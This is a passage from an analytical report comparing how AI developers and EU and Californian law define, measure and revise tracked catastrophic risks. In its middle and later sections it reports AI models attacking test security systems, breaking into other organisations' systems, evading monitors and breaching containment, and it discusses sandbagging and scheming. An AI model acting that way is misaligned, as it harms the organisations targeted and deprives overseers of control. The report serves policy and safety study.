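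Nobody knows whether a model could reach that level, which is a reason to at least make persuasion a research category. OpenAI created research categories for capabilities that could "cause or contribute to severe harm" but did not meet its tests. With persuasion among them, it could have kept studying the old thresholds without testing every release. By May 2026, OpenAI had brought harmful manipulation back in a separate document written for European and Californian law, though OpenAI (2026) still called the Preparedness Framework "the foundation" of its approach.

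### Does a danger have to be measurable?

Mowshowitz objects more broadly that the five tests exclude any risk until someone has named a specific threat and found a way to measure it. In his view, a developer that can "only defend against moves I can lay out in detail" will do well enough while its models do nothing surprising, but badly against a model that is better than its developers at finding ways to cause harm. He considers such models the main reason to have a framework.

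The best reply is that a threshold cannot trigger safeguards if nobody can measure it. A threshold is meant to commit a company in advance to adding safeguards after a given test result, even when they are expensive and a release date is near. If staff cannot tell whether a model has crossed the threshold, leaders can always decide that it has not.

The "unknown unknowns" workstream illustrates the problem. Mowshowitz rated GPT-4 Turbo, an OpenAI model from November 2023, in all five of the framework's areas on a scale from 1 (Low) to 4 (Critical). Unknown unknowns got the highest score, 2.2. The rating may express a sensible worry, but it is hard to say what result would have raised it to 3. Stein-Perlman welcomed the workstream's removal, writing that it "never made sense and OpenAI ignored it".

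I think this reply is a good argument against setting a threshold for a danger nobody has identified, but a poor one against paying a team to look for one, because a search needs no threshold. In the 2025 framework, OpenAI promises to review the tracked categories periodically or when it learns something significant, but it no longer describes a standing search. Its announcement of the new version did not mention that the workstream was gone.

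It is also unclear who would do the searching. In 2023 this was the Preparedness team's job. *OpenAI preparedness team* (Constantin, 2026) cites a Financial Times report that OpenAI disbanded the team in July 2026. OpenAI disputes this and says the team remains.

Dangers that have a name but no good test are harder to handle. Mowshowitz suggests writing High and Critical thresholds for them anyway, judging them qualitatively, and treating a model as High whenever the company suspects it might be. OpenAI has done something similar for a tracked risk. In August 2026 it tightened its controls on Astra before it had finished testing, because it could not rule out the Critical level. A company can therefore act on incomplete measurements, but doing so leads to false alarms. With very poor tests, it might never be able to rule a danger out, so every release would trigger the safeguards.

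Measurement has also improved since 2025. While preparing Astra for release, OpenAI gave models extremely difficult hacking tasks and watched whether they would attack the surrounding security systems instead of solving the task. GPT-5.6 Sol, running without its usual safeguards, tried to attack them in 56% of the tests, and Astra never did. OpenAI also tested whether Astra would try to get round an automatic reviewer that had refused to allow an action, and it never did.

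Both tests are directly relevant to undermining safeguards, so OpenAI can now measure part of a risk that it does not formally track. But Stein-Perlman had warned that tests of behaviour cannot provide strong evidence that a model is not scheming, because a scheming model could misbehave so rarely that testers would never see it.

### How Meta revised its tests

Meta dealt differently with harms that are hard to specify. In April 2026, *Scaling How We Build and Test Our Most Advanced AI* (2026) announced the *Advanced AI Scaling Framework*, the successor to Meta's 2025 framework. The new framework keeps the four tests, with one change of wording, and adds a third area, loss of control. Meta defines this as a situation in which people lose the ability to direct, modify, contain or shut down an AI system with significant effects on the world, and cannot feasibly regain that ability.

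Meta considered many of the possible catastrophes unforeseeable, so it asked which controls would have to fail first rather than trying to list them all. It chose two: the ability to evaluate a model before deployment and the ability to monitor it in operation. Testers can then look for capabilities that would defeat those controls, such as recognising a test and behaving differently in it, or disabling or corrupting a monitor. These capabilities closely resemble sandbagging and undermining safeguards, so Meta's main framework includes much of what OpenAI keeps in its research categories.

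This approach would not persuade someone who doubted the danger. The tests require a causal path to catastrophe, but Meta assumes the last part of that path, that catastrophic harm would "eventually materialize" once a system stopped performing as intended. Meta also defines loss of control as something people cannot reverse, so it automatically passes the test for irremediable harm. Still, the approach gives testers something to measure without requiring them to predict the final disaster, which answers part of Mowshowitz's objection.

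The new framework also has a second list for outcomes that need more research before Meta can measure them. Meta promises to review the framework at least once a year and holds workshops with experts to look for new catastrophic outcomes. It will add any risk that meets the four tests, drawing on incidents and near misses as well as published research. Meta acknowledges in a footnote that there may always be "unknown unknowns".

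### What counts as new

Meta reworded its "net new" test in 2026, which corrected the main fault of a moving baseline. In 2025 the company asked whether anyone could already cause the outcome with existing tools, so a rival's dangerous model could have counted as one of those tools and taken the risk off Meta's list. The 2026 version compares the outcome with what people could do "without access to general-purpose AI". OpenAI's test also leaves frontier AI out of the baseline.

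OpenAI takes rivals' behaviour into account after it has chosen which risks to track. If another developer releases a comparably dangerous model without similar safeguards, OpenAI may relax its own safeguards while continuing to track the risk. It must first confirm what has happened and judge that the change would not meaningfully increase the overall risk. It must also announce the change and remain more protective than the other developer.

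An existing harm can still count as "net new" if AI makes it cheaper to cause. Criminals already run large frauds, but Meta's 2026 framework includes mass fraud and extortion on the grounds that AI could make them much cheaper or faster. Persuasion would probably pass the test for the same reason. Governments could already pay for skilled propaganda in 2021, and OpenAI worried in 2023 that models could produce it at almost no cost.

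The choice of baseline can matter more when a company sets its thresholds. OpenAI measures its models' help with biological weapons against the tools available in 2021, but measures their help with AI research against its own researchers' work in 2024. Mowshowitz pointed out that with a 2021 baseline, OpenAI's models in April 2025 would already have been very close to the High level for self-improvement.

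### What happens to slow harms

The last test excludes a harm only if it is both gradual and possible to remedy. An engineered disease would take weeks or months to spread, but it passes the test because there might be no adequate way to stop it. Mowshowitz, who had attacked this test when Meta introduced it, partly defends it on the grounds that a developer has less need to prevent a harm before release if people can deal with it after it begins.

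The remedy is hard to judge because someone must do so years before anyone needs it. A remedy that exists on paper may fail because nobody notices the harm in time, or because the people responsible have reasons not to act. Remedies for gradual harms are especially likely to fail in these ways, because the damage on any one day is too small to force a decision.

Another problem is that a partly remediable harm can still be catastrophic. If a slow harm would kill 100,000 people and the best available response would save 60,000, the remaining 40,000 deaths would be far above OpenAI's standard for severe harm. Yet Meta names harms that are "partially remediable" as an example of what its framework may leave to other safety processes. It would be better to ask whether the harm remaining after a realistic response would still be catastrophic.

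Meta's entry on fraud shows that whether a harm qualifies depends heavily on how it is described. Each victim loses money immediately, but the total becomes catastrophic only as losses accumulate across many victims. If Meta can list fraud on that basis, other harms that build up from many small injuries might qualify too.

### The framework after Astra

OpenAI wrote in April 2025 that it expected to update its framework again before any model reached a Critical level. But it used its existing thresholds when it assessed Astra in August 2026. Astra was the first model to receive a Critical cyber rating, according to Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026).

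A 2025 change had made that rating easier to reach. A model can qualify in either of two ways. One is to carry out a new kind of attack when given only a goal, which OpenAI left as it was in 2023. The other, which OpenAI cited for Astra, is to find and exploit unknown flaws. In 2023 a model had to do so "across all software projects", which no set of tests could have confirmed. The 2025 version requires "many hardened real-world critical systems". Mowshowitz considered the cyber thresholds essentially unchanged, but OpenAI's evidence on Astra came from one browser engine, a hardened browser and a hardened operating system, and could hardly have supported a claim about all software. For a risk already on the list, making the threshold easier to measure also made it more likely to trigger safeguards.

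On 18 August, a few weeks after its agents broke into Hugging Face, OpenAI announced that it needed an approach that "builds on and extends beyond" its current framework. Constantin (2026) described this as a rewrite in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, while OpenAI said the framework would "evolve" to cover both training and deployment.

Some of the new rules do not depend on the list of categories. OpenAI now requires monitoring of all reinforcement learning and evaluations that use tools, for any model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol. Previously, it concentrated monitoring on the work it considered most dangerous. The new requirement depends on a model's general ability, so the monitors can catch harmful behaviour that nobody has assigned to a category. They still need a description of what to look for, such as unauthorised access, data theft or attempts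 to defeat safeguards.

In September, OpenAI wrote that it was working on a framework to codify the safety documentation it wanted for frontier training runs. *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on 18 November, arranges OpenAI's safeguards by stage, from research through internal use to public release. OpenAI does not appear to have published a third version of the Preparedness Framework by early December 2026. It has therefore changed how it supervises its models but has not yet announced whether the rewritten framework will keep the five tests or the three categories they produced.

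## How Anthropic and Google DeepMind draw and redraw their lists

OpenAI has tracked the same three categories since April 2025. In that time, Anthropic has published six new versions of its framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, and Google DeepMind has published two new versions of its Frontier Safety Framework. Some of these revisions added or dropped a category, while others reworded a category's threshold, which can matter just as much.

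### Anthropic's list since 2023

Anthropic's first policy, from September 2023, required stronger safeguards once a model substantially increased the risk of catastrophic misuse or showed early signs of acting autonomously. The company grouped the safeguards into AI Safety Levels (ASLs). GovAI notes that Anthropic promised to pause if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before a model reached the next level.

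The later changes to the list appear below, with the reasons Anthropic gives in its running record of updates and in the changelog of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026). Two other versions, 2.2 and 3.2, changed only rules on security and oversight.

| Version | Change to the list | Reason given |
|---|---|---|
| 2.0, October 2024 | Added AI research and development; reduced autonomous replication to a "checkpoint" that prompts more testing | AI research could advance faster than anyone can assess the risks; replication at the level first described did not call for stronger safeguards |
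| 2.1, March 2025 | Added a CBRN threshold for help to moderately resourced state programmes; split AI research into two thresholds | To clarify which capabilities need more than ASL-3 safeguards |
| 3.0, February 2026 | Gave misaligned AI its own threshold; narrowed CBRN to chemical and biological weapons; widened AI research to other key fields | The changelog refers readers to a separate announcement |
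| 3.1, April 2026 | Reworded the automated research threshold | Readers had found it ambiguous |
| 3.3, May 2026 | Rewrote the threshold for novel chemical and biological weapons | To match the threat model better |
| 3.4, July 2026 | Redefined the automated research threshold again | It had "proven difficult to operationalize" |

Anthropic admits that it set the replication threshold before it understood the threat well, so that it would have one while it learned more. OpenAI demoted replication in 2025 because its threat models were immature. By setting a threshold early, Anthropic at least gave testers something to measure, and it could drop the threshold once it knew more.

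Anthropic added the misalignment category partly because its earlier threshold had become hard to assess. Under the 2025 policy, Anthropic had to argue in writing that it had dealt with misalignment once a model could fully automate entry-level AI research. In February 2026 it judged that Claude Opus 4.6 had not reached that level, but conceded that ruling this out was becoming harder and more subjective. It published a report on the risk of sabotage anyway, and two weeks later version 3.0 of the policy gave misalignment a threshold that does not depend on how well a model does research. The new threshold applies to models that people rely on heavily, that have access to sensitive assets, and that are moderately capable of acting on their own and of subterfuge.

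### How Anthropic chooses its threat models

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in February, sets out how the company decides which threats get priority. It looks at:

- how much damage a threat could do and how likely that damage is
- whether AI clearly adds to the danger from other technologies and existing conditions
- whether the scenario still looks plausible beside similar events in history
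- other factors, such as whether work on this threat would help with others, and whether there would be enough early warning to respond

Anthropic weighs these considerations together, whereas OpenAI and Meta each use a screen that a risk must pass in full. A risk could therefore do poorly on one of Anthropic's criteria and still make the list. The company sometimes makes a rough estimate of expected damage, which is

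expected damage = sum over all possible harms of (probability × size).

At other times it reasons informally. It has not published scores for the risks it left out, so outsiders cannot check how it applied its published criteria to those risks.

The estimate does help assess dangers that cause harm only indirectly. Suppose a catastrophe has probability *p* and would do damage *D*. If sabotage by AI models raised that probability by half, to 1.5*p*, it would add 0.5*pD* in expected damage, half the expected damage of the original danger. Anthropic uses this reasoning to justify prioritizing sabotage. The same calculation weakens OpenAI's case for not tracking sandbagging or the undermining of safeguards, which rested partly on the fact that neither causes harm directly.

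The historical check is riskier. Anthropic gives lower priority to kinds of attack that have been rare or less damaging in the past, unless it has specific reasons to expect AI to change the pattern. British officials relied on history in a similar way when they based their worst case for a new disease on SARS. Anthropic's exception guards against the same error, but only if someone looks for ways AI might change the pattern.

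### What a category does under the 2026 policy

Until February 2026, Anthropic's policy required the company to have matching safeguards or stop when it crossed one of its thresholds. The new policy separates what Anthropic plans to do itself from what it thinks the whole industry should do. Anthropic explains the change as a response to a collective action problem: if one developer paused while others continued with weak protections, the least careful companies would set the pace and the careful one would lose its ability to do safety research.

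Anthropic's recommendations for developers on novel biological weapons go well beyond its own commitments. It recommends that developers make it unlikely that even a well-resourced team could reliably jailbreak a model or steal it, which would probably require security close to SL4, a demanding standard from the research organisation RAND. Anthropic itself promises protections at least as strong as its existing ASL-3 measures, applied to more kinds of use, and advice to policymakers on detecting such threats early.

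Anthropic's main obligation for each risk category it lists is now to analyse the risk publicly. Every three to six months, it must publish a risk report that covers each threat model, the evidence about its AI models, the safeguards in place and the risk that remains. The report must also explain why the benefits justify the remaining risk and how Anthropic chose the threat models. In February, Anthropic rated the risk from novel chemical and biological weapons as low, with substantial uncertainty, and the other three risks as very low.

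The policy also requires a safety roadmap, a set of public goals on which Anthropic will grade itself. One goal was to build an internal method that found as many ways past its chemical and biological safeguards as all the outside participants in its bug bounty, which pays people to report weaknesses. According to Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates*, the company met this goal with an automated system in October 2026, almost three months early.

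In its *Frontier Safety Roadmap*, Anthropic says it hopes the roadmap's goals will act as a "forcing function" that makes departments work together on something difficult. It says its older policy did this for the ASL-3 protections. But under that policy, Anthropic could not go ahead without the protections. If it misses a roadmap goal, it has to admit this publicly, which is a weaker incentive but may allow more ambitious goals.

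Most of the firm duties that remain depend on the threshold for automated AI research, so its wording matters more than that of any other threshold. Once a model crosses that threshold, Anthropic must get an outside review of any risk report whose public version leaves out important information. It must also delay development or release if its safety case is not strong enough, but only when it has a clear lead or strong evidence that every relevant competitor has strong safeguards.

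### Three boundaries that moved in 2026

A model crosses the automated research threshold if it could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or if AI progress doubles in speed for reasons that plausibly include automation.

Anthropic uses an example to explain what it means for the pace of AI progress to double. If developers triple their computing power in a year and make their algorithms three times as efficient, the effective scale of AI training grows ninefold (3 × 3). Two years at that rate would bring an 81-fold increase (9 × 9), so the pace has doubled when an 81-fold increase happens in one year. Doubling researchers' productivity would not necessarily double the pace of progress.

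In July, Anthropic added that progress must be twice as fast as both the rate it would otherwise expect and the fastest sustained rate in the past without much help from AI. Suppose good ideas had become harder to find, so that people working alone could now manage only a threefold increase a year, while AI tools kept the increase at ninefold. AI would have doubled the pace people could manage alone, but the model would not cross the threshold this way because progress would be no faster than before.

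Anthropic's reason is that the threshold is meant to catch the start of runaway self-improvement, and steady progress is not evidence of that. This is reasonable, but it means AI could take over a large share of research before the company's strictest duties apply. The timing is also awkward, because Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview, published in April, concludes that the model had not crossed the threshold, but with less confidence than for any earlier model.

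Anthropic's revised threshold for novel weapons includes those that could do about as much damage as COVID-19, whereas the February version covered only those that could do far more. The revision also narrows the threshold, because a model crosses it only if it can stand in for one of the few hundred leading specialists a well-resourced team would otherwise need to recruit. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Risk Report* (2026), considers this a sensible main scenario but worries about ignoring other routes to such a weapon. Britain's mistake with influenza was also to rely on a single scenario.

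The third change kept the name of the misalignment category but altered what it covers. In February, Anthropic's threat model included models that raised the risk of catastrophe through "more innocent mistakes" in high-stakes settings. By August, according to Mowshowitz, it excluded careless code and honest mistakes. He objects that much of the harm in OpenAI's July incidents was incidental to the models' goals.

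Mowshowitz accepts that companies must sometimes relax their rules, because otherwise they would never dare to write strict ones. But he thinks they should need much better reasons than they do now, especially when a model is close to a threshold. If a model crosses a threshold but seems harmless, he expects its developer to rewrite the threshold or find a way around it. He also expects developers to act cautiously when a model is plainly dangerous but has not technically crossed a threshold, which fits Anthropic's handling of cyberattacks.

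### Cyberattack before and after Claude Mythos Preview

Anthropic's 2024 and 2025 policies listed cyber operations as a capability to investigate but set no threshold for it. In its February 2026 risk report, the company left the risk of cyberattacks to its threat intelligence staff, who watch for misuse and help develop defences.

On 24 February, the day version 3.0 of its Responsible Scaling Policy took effect, Anthropic gave its staff an early version of Mythos Preview. In testing, the model found and exploited previously unknown flaws in major operating systems and web browsers without human help. Anthropic decided not to release the model generally, largely because of this ability, and offered it to organisations that maintain important software so that they could fix flaws. Anthropic states in a footnote to the system card that the decision "does not stem from Responsible Scaling Policy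 requirements".

The company has since revised the policy four times without adding cyberattack, although cyber risk has continued to affect its releases. In June it released one model in two forms. By Anthropic's description, Claude Fable 5 is for general use and has safeguards that block high-risk tasks in cybersecurity and biology, while Claude Mythos 5 is for a few trusted partners. Johnson (2026) reports in *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* that the company postponed its next frontier model at the end of November to strengthen safeguards against unauthorised hacking. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, said the company could extend the delay if progress was unsatisfactory by January.

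Cyberattacks do appear on two of Anthropic's other lists. The framework Anthropic publishes to comply with Californian law covers cyber offence, CBRN weapons, sabotage and loss of control. In June 2026, Anthropic proposed legislation that would prioritise biological weapons, offensive cyber operations, loss of control and automated research.

One defence of the omission is that a cyberattack may not be catastrophic enough by itself. Anthropic reserves the word "catastrophic" for harms such as existential threats or the fundamental destabilisation of global systems, a much higher threshold than OpenAI sets for severe harm. Mowshowitz understands this argument but finds the omission odd, because Anthropic has to deal with the risk in practice.

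Anthropic restricted Mythos Preview without having a cyber threshold, while OpenAI, which had one, planned similar restrictions on Astra's most advanced functions. A developer can evidently be careful about a risk it has not listed. But outsiders could not know beforehand what level of hacking ability would lead Anthropic to withhold a model, and the company could have released this one without breaking its policy. Listing cyber risk would also have required Anthropic to assess the remaining risk in every risk report. Since the company already tests for cyber capability and acts on the results, adding the category would be a relatively small burden.

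### Google DeepMind's critical capability levels

Google DeepMind builds its framework around thresholds it calls "critical capability levels". To set one, its staff study how a model could cause severe harm in a given field, then work out the minimum ability a model would need to play a part in that harm. This method ties each threshold to a threat model, but the staff must first decide which fields to study.

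Google DeepMind lists four versions of its Frontier Safety Framework. The first, in May 2024, covered four domains (autonomy, biosecurity, cybersecurity and machine-learning research), according to *Google DeepMind Frontier Safety Framework Version 1.0* in AGORA, a database of AI laws and policies.

In February 2025 Google DeepMind widened its biosecurity domain to cover chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and stopped treating autonomy as a separate domain. It also divided the framework into misuse and deceptive alignment, according to AGORA's *Google DeepMind Frontier Safety Framework Version 2.0*. Deceptive alignment means a model appears to share its developer's aims while pursuing others. The company's thresholds for this risk concerned whether a model understood its situation well enough, and could act stealthily enough, to undermine human control.

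The third version of Google DeepMind's framework, released in September 2025, added harmful manipulation. Google DeepMind (2025) said it had also sharpened its definitions to identify the threats that need the strictest governance, and that it would continue to apply some safeguards before a model reached a critical level. By then the company had linked misalignment more closely to AI research. It reasoned that a model good enough to speed up research would probably work inside the developer's own systems, where it could do the most damage.

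Version 3.1, in April 2026, took this further by merging the misalignment and machine-learning research domains. It also added "tracked capability levels" alongside the critical ones in certain domains. An independent analysis, *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, welcomes the new levels and a stricter security standard. It notes that this was the only version the company published without a press release. Google DeepMind did add a short note about the tracked levels to its September announcement.

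Anthropic did the opposite two months earlier, when it separated misalignment from AI research. Both companies worry most about models working inside AI developers, so the difference may be small in the near term. But Anthropic expects its misalignment threshold may later apply to models in government and other sensitive settings, where a model could do great harm without being a good AI researcher. Google DeepMind may be slower to catch that danger with a merged domain, depending on how it writes its levels.

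### Why only one of them tracks manipulation

Google DeepMind added harmful manipulation five months after OpenAI removed persuasion. Its 2025 threshold describes a model that people could misuse to cause severe harm by systematically and substantially changing beliefs and behaviour in high-stakes situations. Anthropic has never had a threshold for manipulation. The companies may disagree about how severe the danger is, whether anyone can measure it, or what a developer should do about it.

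Severity explains little of the difference in how the companies treat AI manipulation. Google DeepMind's threshold applies only where severe harm would follow, so the company need not believe that persuasive AI is usually dangerous. Anthropic's idea of catastrophe includes the destabilisation of global systems, which mass manipulation might cause. OpenAI's definition excludes purely political damage. A model that swung an election could meet Google DeepMind's threshold, if the company considers that harm severe, but fall outside OpenAI's definition. The companies disagree about which harms count, though they may expect much the same effects from such a model.

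How well a company can measure a risk affects whether it commits to tracking it. *Indicator Risk Analysis and Evaluation* (2025), part of a comparison of AI companies by the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk, describes Google DeepMind's manipulation threshold as exploratory. OpenAI requires good evaluations before it will track a risk. Anthropic took a similar view in its 2024 and 2025 policies, acknowledging the risks of highly persuasive models but making no commitment because it considered the capability too poorly understood.

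However, poor measurement can't be the whole explanation, because OpenAI's tracked categories have measurement problems too. The same Future of Life Institute comparison found no clear link between the thresholds in OpenAI's framework and specific tests. Manipulation can also be tested. Anthropic gave Mythos Preview to outside groups, including government bodies, who evaluated it for harmful manipulation among other risks. Its own staff also test whether models will help run influence campaigns. The companies seem to differ over how good a test must be before a risk goes on the list. Google DeepMind was willing to list manipulation first and improve the measurement afterwards.

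The clearest difference is in the developer's role. OpenAI relies mostly on monitoring after release and on society to deal with manipulation, and Anthropic also treats influence campaigns as misuse to detect and stop. Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence Report* (2026) describes influence operations as one of seven kinds of harmful activity that the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. Anthropic's criteria for choosing threat models also support this approach, since they favour prevention where early warning is hard to get, and a propaganda campaign usually leaves traces before it does the most harm.

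Google DeepMind can also monitor use, but under its threshold it has committed to checking before release whether a model has become too manipulative. OpenAI and Anthropic's approach of monitoring use is probably enough against campaigns that people with ordinary skills run through a company's own service. But a company cannot monitor what people do with a stolen copy of its model, and monitoring is a weak defence against the kind of highly persuasive model that worries Mowshowitz.

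Anthropic and Google DeepMind have not publicly debated each other on how to choose and revise the risks they track. Judging by what each has written about its own framework, they disagree mainly about the developer's role, and to a lesser extent about how much measurement is needed to list a risk.

### Who can change the lists

All twelve frameworks in METR's survey include a policy on updates, but the approval they require varies. At Anthropic, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who is in charge of carrying out the framework, propose changes. The board approves them after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that can appoint directors and has no financial stake in the company. Anthropic must publish each new version by the day it takes effect and record what has changed.

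The same two executives approve the risk reports, including the judgement of whether a model has crossed a threshold. They can therefore propose to reword a threshold that they also apply, and the board is the main check on them. The Trust must be consulted but cannot veto the wording. Since April 2026 it has been able to demand an outside review of a risk report, but Mowshowitz notes that it did not demand one for the August report.

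Google DeepMind added a governance section to its framework in version 3.1. The independent analysis of that version calls the section thin and finds that the framework still relies on the company's internal judgement, with little external accountability.

The table gives the position in December 2026, based on the latest versions that each company appears to have published.

| | Anthropic | Google DeepMind |
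|---|---|---|
| Version | 3.4, July 2026 | 3.1, April 2026 |
| Weapons | Chemical and biological, with separate thresholds for known and novel weapons | CBRN |
| Cyberattack | Not in this policy | Tracked |
| AI research | Tracked, as part of automated research in key fields | Tracked, merged with misalignment |
| Misalignment | Tracked separately | Tracked, merged with AI research |
| Manipulation | Not in this policy | Tracked, with a threshold first described as exploratory |
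| Who can change the list | The board, on a proposal from the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, after consulting the Trust | The company, by internal decision |

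## What European and American law requires developers to assess

These companies can drop a category from their own frameworks without a regulator's permission, but laws in the European Union, California and New York define severe AI risks that developers must address regardless. The EU names four risks and requires developers to look for others, while California and New York each define a fixed set of risks and don't require developers to look beyond it.

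### How the EU defines systemic risk

The AI Act, which the EU adopted in 2024, places its strictest duties on developers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk". A risk is systemic if it meets three conditions:

- It is specific to the capabilities of the most advanced models.
- It has a significant impact on the EU market, either because the model reaches so many people or because it could foreseeably harm public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society as a whole.
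- The impact can spread widely through the businesses that build on the model and the people who use it.

The Act doesn't specify a number of deaths or a sum of money. Its definition works as a general clause, like the one in the Chemical Weapons Convention, and can cover damage to democracy, which OpenAI's definition of severe harm leaves out.

The Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ computing operations. The European Commission's *General Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024) explains that the Commission may update this figure as the technology develops.

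To meet these duties, developers can follow the voluntary General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which the Commission published in July 2025. The Future of Life Institute's *Code of Practice Explorer* notes that following the Code is not conclusive evidence of complying with the Act. The institute's *Safety & Security Chapter* reproduces the part on systemic risk, with a statement by the independent experts who chaired the drafting. The experts had assumed that the rules would apply to only 5 to 15 companies, and warned that hundreds of models could pass the computing threshold within a few years.

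### Four named risks and a search for others

A company that signs the Code must always treat four risks as systemic:

- CBRN attacks or accidents
- loss of control, in which people can no longer reliably direct, modify or shut down a model
- cyber offence, meaning large-scale, sophisticated attacks, including attacks on critical infrastructure
- harmful manipulation, which distorts the beliefs or behaviour of large populations or important decision-makers

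The company must also search for other risks, in three steps:

1. It lists risks that its model could pose to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society as a whole. The Code gives examples to draw on, from major accidents and loss of privacy to concentration of power and harm to animals.
2. It analyses the characteristics and sources of each risk.
3. It decides which of the risks are systemic.

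When drawing up the list, the company must consider accidents and near misses involving its own and similar models, and any relevant information from the EU's AI Office or scientific advisers. It must also gather evidence by means other than testing the model, such as expert panels, forecasts and public surveys. This is a wider search than WHO's 2017 committee made.

For the second step, the Code gives three essential characteristics, which closely follow the Act's definition. It adds six that strengthen the case for calling a risk systemic. The risk may grow with a model's capabilities or its number of users, develop too fast for anyone to respond, set off other risks, or be hard to reverse. It may also allow a few people to cause disproportionate harm.

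The Code's list of possible sources of risk is much longer. It has 14 capabilities, such as evading human oversight, and 10 tendencies, such as colluding with other AI models. Another 13 entries describe how a developer releases or protects a model and the setting in which people use it.

This process is less strict than OpenAI's five tests. Speed and irreversibility count in favour of listing a risk, but a slow or reversible harm can still qualify. The company can also identify a risk that it can't measure. The Code's preamble calls for precaution where the data are too poor for a complete assessment.

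The first essential characteristic probably excludes the most risks. Emotional dependence on chatbots, for instance, could harm millions of people, and public mental health is among the Code's examples. But people can also become dependent on much weaker models, so a company could conclude that the risk is not specific to the most advanced models and leave it out. Others in the EU may still address it. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reports that an advisory forum under the Act discussed AI companions as a possible topic in November.

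Under the same condition, a company could argue that a risk is no longer specific to the frontier once ordinary models gain the dangerous ability. It could not use this argument to avoid assessing the four named risks, because signatories must assess them anyway.

For each named risk, a company must also define measurable tiers of capability, including at least one that its model has not reached. For a risk it finds itself, it may use other criteria if tiers are unsuitable. This distinction is sensible because it lets a company list a danger first and improve the measurements later, whereas OpenAI's tests keep a danger off its tracked list until someone can measure it. For both kinds of risk, the company must write scenarios, run evaluations, and estimate how likely and how severe the harm would be. It may proceed with a model only if it judges the risks acceptable.

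### What OpenAI assesses for regulators

OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework, which it wrote to comply with the EU Code and Californian law, treats several risks differently from its Preparedness Framework.

| Risk | Preparedness Framework (2025) | Frontier Governance Framework (2026) |
|---|---|---|
| Cyberattack | Tracked | Three tiers |
| Biological and chemical weapons | Tracked | Three tiers |
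| Nuclear and radiological weapons | Research category | Listed under CBRN, but the upper tiers describe only biological and chemical threats |
| AI self-improvement | Tracked | Part of loss of control |
| Long-range autonomy, sandbagging, undermining safeguards | Research categories | Largely covered by the tiers for loss of control |
| Manipulation | Removed (as "persuasion") | Listed, with no tiers |

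The legal framework therefore assesses risks that OpenAI's own framework leaves out or only studies, but it assesses some much more fully than others. Loss of control is the most substantial addition. A model reaches the second of its three tiers if it matches a human expert on long, complex tasks and can reliably evade several kinds of detection, including monitoring of its written reasoning. At the third tier, the model outperforms the best experts, and monitoring can no longer reliably rule out that it is evading human control.

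OpenAI calls these tiers exploratory, except where they concern self-improvement. It does not explain how it would grade a model that had an expert's skill but was bad at hiding its actions. The word "reliably" could also matter, because Astra sometimes evaded OpenAI's monitors when instructed to.

OpenAI does much less about manipulation. It has no tiers for this risk and does not yet estimate its probability or severity, though the Code requires both for a named risk. The public document is a summary, and the AI Office is entitled to a full version that may contain more, but judging by the published text, OpenAI's treatment of manipulation falls short of the Code. The Code requires testing before release as well as monitoring afterward, though OpenAI may be right to prefer monitoring.

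OpenAI's four categories are the same four that the Code names. The company says it uses a variety of structured processes to identify risks, but it does not list any risks that it considered and rejected. Outsiders therefore cannot tell how thoroughly it looked for others.

OpenAI's legal department oversees changes to the document and decides which updates are necessary. Safety staff and executives can propose changes, two board-level bodies review the important ones, and the company publishes its reasons within 30 days. This process should keep the list of risks in line with the law, but it gives OpenAI little reason to add a risk before regulators do.

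### Updating and enforcing the Code

The AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises these models, can lead a formal update of the Code when the technology or the risks change. In its *General FAQ*, the Commission promises a review at least every two years, so the first should come by summer 2027. The Office may propose a faster procedure for updates and issue guidance between reviews.

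The chairs went further, recommending that emergency updates be allowed to take effect immediately in rare cases. They also wanted a foresight unit because, in their experience, nobody at the AI Office was responsible for following the frontier of AI development and working out what it meant for the Office. Promising regular reviews may not be enough, since WHO also planned them and then let six years pass.

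The European Commission gained its enforcement powers on 2 August 2026. It can evaluate models, restrict their access to the market, and fine a company up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, according to Stan (2026), in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*. The Commission has given developers until August 2027 to bring models released before August 2025 into compliance.

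On 24 August the AI Office sent its first formal requests for information, as Mätzler describes in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Developers of models with systemic risk had to answer additional questions. Boursorama's *IA : après une série d'incidents, l'UE réclame des informations* (2026) reports that the EU was seeking information from dozens of companies.

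In October, Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reported that the EU was investigating OpenAI and Anthropic, whose models had broken into other organisations' systems. The EU's scientific panel later helped write questions for both companies. According to the European Commission's *AI Act scientific panel holds second regular meeting*, the questions covered every case of a model breaching containment, any effects in the EU, and any changes the companies had since made to their risk assessments. In late November the Commission was still gathering information.

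The list of named risks already covers these incidents, under loss of control. The dispute is about when the law applies. Constantin (2026) reports in *‘AI must remain under human direction’* that some lawyers argue the Act does not cover testing because it exempts research. Henna Virkkunen, the EU's technology chief, considers the existing rules adequate for dealing with rogue AI agents, according to The News International's *Is Europe ready for rogue AI?* (2026). The Code supports her position because it covers development before release, but it is voluntary and cannot extend the Act. If the lawyers are right, the EU would have no power over loss of control until a model reached the market.

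Regulators also depend heavily on what companies tell them. Uuk describes an open letter to EU leaders from three civil society groups, two members of the European Parliament, and researchers including Stuart Russell. The letter points out that the strictest duties rest on companies' own declarations, and calls on the EU to build the capacity to check claims about computing power and test results. Checking how well a company had searched for unlisted risks would be harder still, because an inspector would need to know which dangers the company had failed to consider.

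### California's closed definition

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) took effect in January 2026. It covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, and its main duties apply to developers with annual revenue above $500 million.

Under SB 53, a catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk that a model will materially contribute to death or serious injury for more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in damage to or loss of property. The harm must arise from a single incident in which the model does one of the following:

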